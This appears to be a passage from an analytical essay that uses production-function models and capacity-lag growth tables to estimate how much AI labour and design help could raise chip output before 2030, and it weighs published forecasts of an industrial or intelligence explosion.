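The chip technology estimate is probably too optimistic for the next few years. Much of the historical improvement came from smaller transistors, which required new machines and fabs as well as research, so much of that gain would come only as fast as the machines and fabs could be built. AI can still improve chip designs for existing manufacturing processes. In the previous section's middle case, computing power per wafer rises by 30% a year and total AI computing power grows about 1.8-fold. If AI helped designers make two years' progress in one, computing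 power per wafer would rise by 69% a year and total growth would increase to about 2.3-fold, close to the recent 2.5-fold. These chips would also need enough memory and packaging.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI would eventually shorten the physical steps of expanding chip production. Their views of the near future are closer than their conclusions suggest. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate chip production last, because it requires advanced robots, and they accept that new fabs take years. In their most gradual scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only later.

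### Ten times the labour with the same machines

Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas formula to estimate how output depends on labour and capital, which here means buildings and machines. If labour accounts for a quarter of costs, the formula is

output = labour^0.25 × capital^0.75

with everything measured relative to today. If AI provides ten times as much labour and the capital stays the same, output rises by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8. A hundred times as much labour gives a factor of 3.2. These are single increases in the level of output. Afterwards, further growth requires still more labour or more machines.

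Labour can hold back production even though it is a small share of costs. If a foundry had ten times the machines but no extra workers, the formula would give only 5.6 times the output. Adding AI labour would then raise output by the remaining factor of 1.8, to ten times the original level.

The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that labour can replace machines fairly easily. In a fab it often can't, because no number of engineers can print a 3-nanometre pattern without an EUV machine. The second row of the table uses a formula in which replacing machines is harder:

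output = 1 ÷ (0.25/labour + 0.75/capital)

| Can labour replace machines? | 10 times the labour, same machines | 10 times the labour, twice the machines | 10 times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily (Cobb-Douglas) | × 1.8 | × 3.0 | × 10 |
| With difficulty | × 1.3 | × 2.5 | × 10 |
| Not at all | × 1.0 | × 2.0 | × 10 |

With the harder formula, even unlimited labour would raise output by only a third. That formula is probably the better match for a fab that is already 96.6% full. AI engineers could still get more saleable chips from the same wafers by reducing defects. Raising the yield of a large die from 70% to 85% would give 21% more good dies, and a perfect yield would give 43% more. Chip design is closer to the first row, because it takes a lot of skilled work and relatively little equipment.

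Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, give a much higher estimate for the economy as a whole, where they think AI could raise physical output about tenfold just by directing human workers. They expect a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run companies and two from office workers who move to manual jobs. But they base the factor of three on the gap between average companies and the best ones. TSMC is already the best in its industry, so it has much less to gain this way, though some of its building contractors and suppliers may have more to gain.

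### If AI can also build the machines

The last column of the table differs greatly because capital grows along with labour. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could make more machines without people. Automating research alone might not have that effect.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work with the production methods of 2017. It finds that physical output could double about every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. The estimate uses US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from each other and what equipment they own. It accounts for the fact that one input can't always replace another by expanding all the industries together in the proportions they need.

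But an average over 402 industries can hide the slowest parts of the chip supply chain. A car factory can start production within a year of groundbreaking, while a leading-edge fab takes three to five years to reach full output. This delay matters even when the money is available. At its 2025 rate of revenue, TSMC would take about 16 months to bring in as much as its capital spending over the previous five years, but it could not have rebuilt its fabs in that time.

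A simple model shows how much the wait matters. Suppose an industry orders new capacity each year equal to a fixed fraction s of what it has, and the new capacity arrives T years later. Its continuous growth rate g then satisfies

g = s × e^(−gT)

The table uses a value of s (0.69) at which capacity would double every year if it arrived immediately.

| Wait for new capacity | Time to double | Growth per year |
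|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 100% |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 56% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 41% |
| 4 years | 2.7 years | 29% |

If AI cut the wait from four years to two, growth would rise from 29% to 41% a year with the same rate of investment. That would be a large change for the chip industry, but still far from a doubling every year. AI could also make machines cheaper, so the industry could order more of them each year. But in *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect very large extra costs if builders try to finish factories in weeks instead of a year or two.

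Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows mathematically why these waits matter even for the most extreme forecasts. He calls the time needed to go once around a feedback loop its generation time. If that time stays fixed, growth can keep accelerating but can never approach infinity by a particular date, however large the improvement in each round. That would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

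Other models allow for such growth much sooner. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops, one in which research improves further research and one in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. Ord argues that recent models based on economics make this kind of growth look easier to reach than it is. Even if software did improve that fast, TSMC would still have to make the chips, and better AI could increase demand for them long before it shortened the time needed to build fabs.

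For chip production before 2030, when such AI arrives matters as much as what it can do. At current speeds, a fab must start construction between 2025 and 2027 to reach full output by the start of 2030. AI that could not take over physical construction until 2029 would be too late to help build those fabs, though it could still help raise their yields. A better chip design could still arrive in time, as long as there are enough wafers, packaging and memory to make it.
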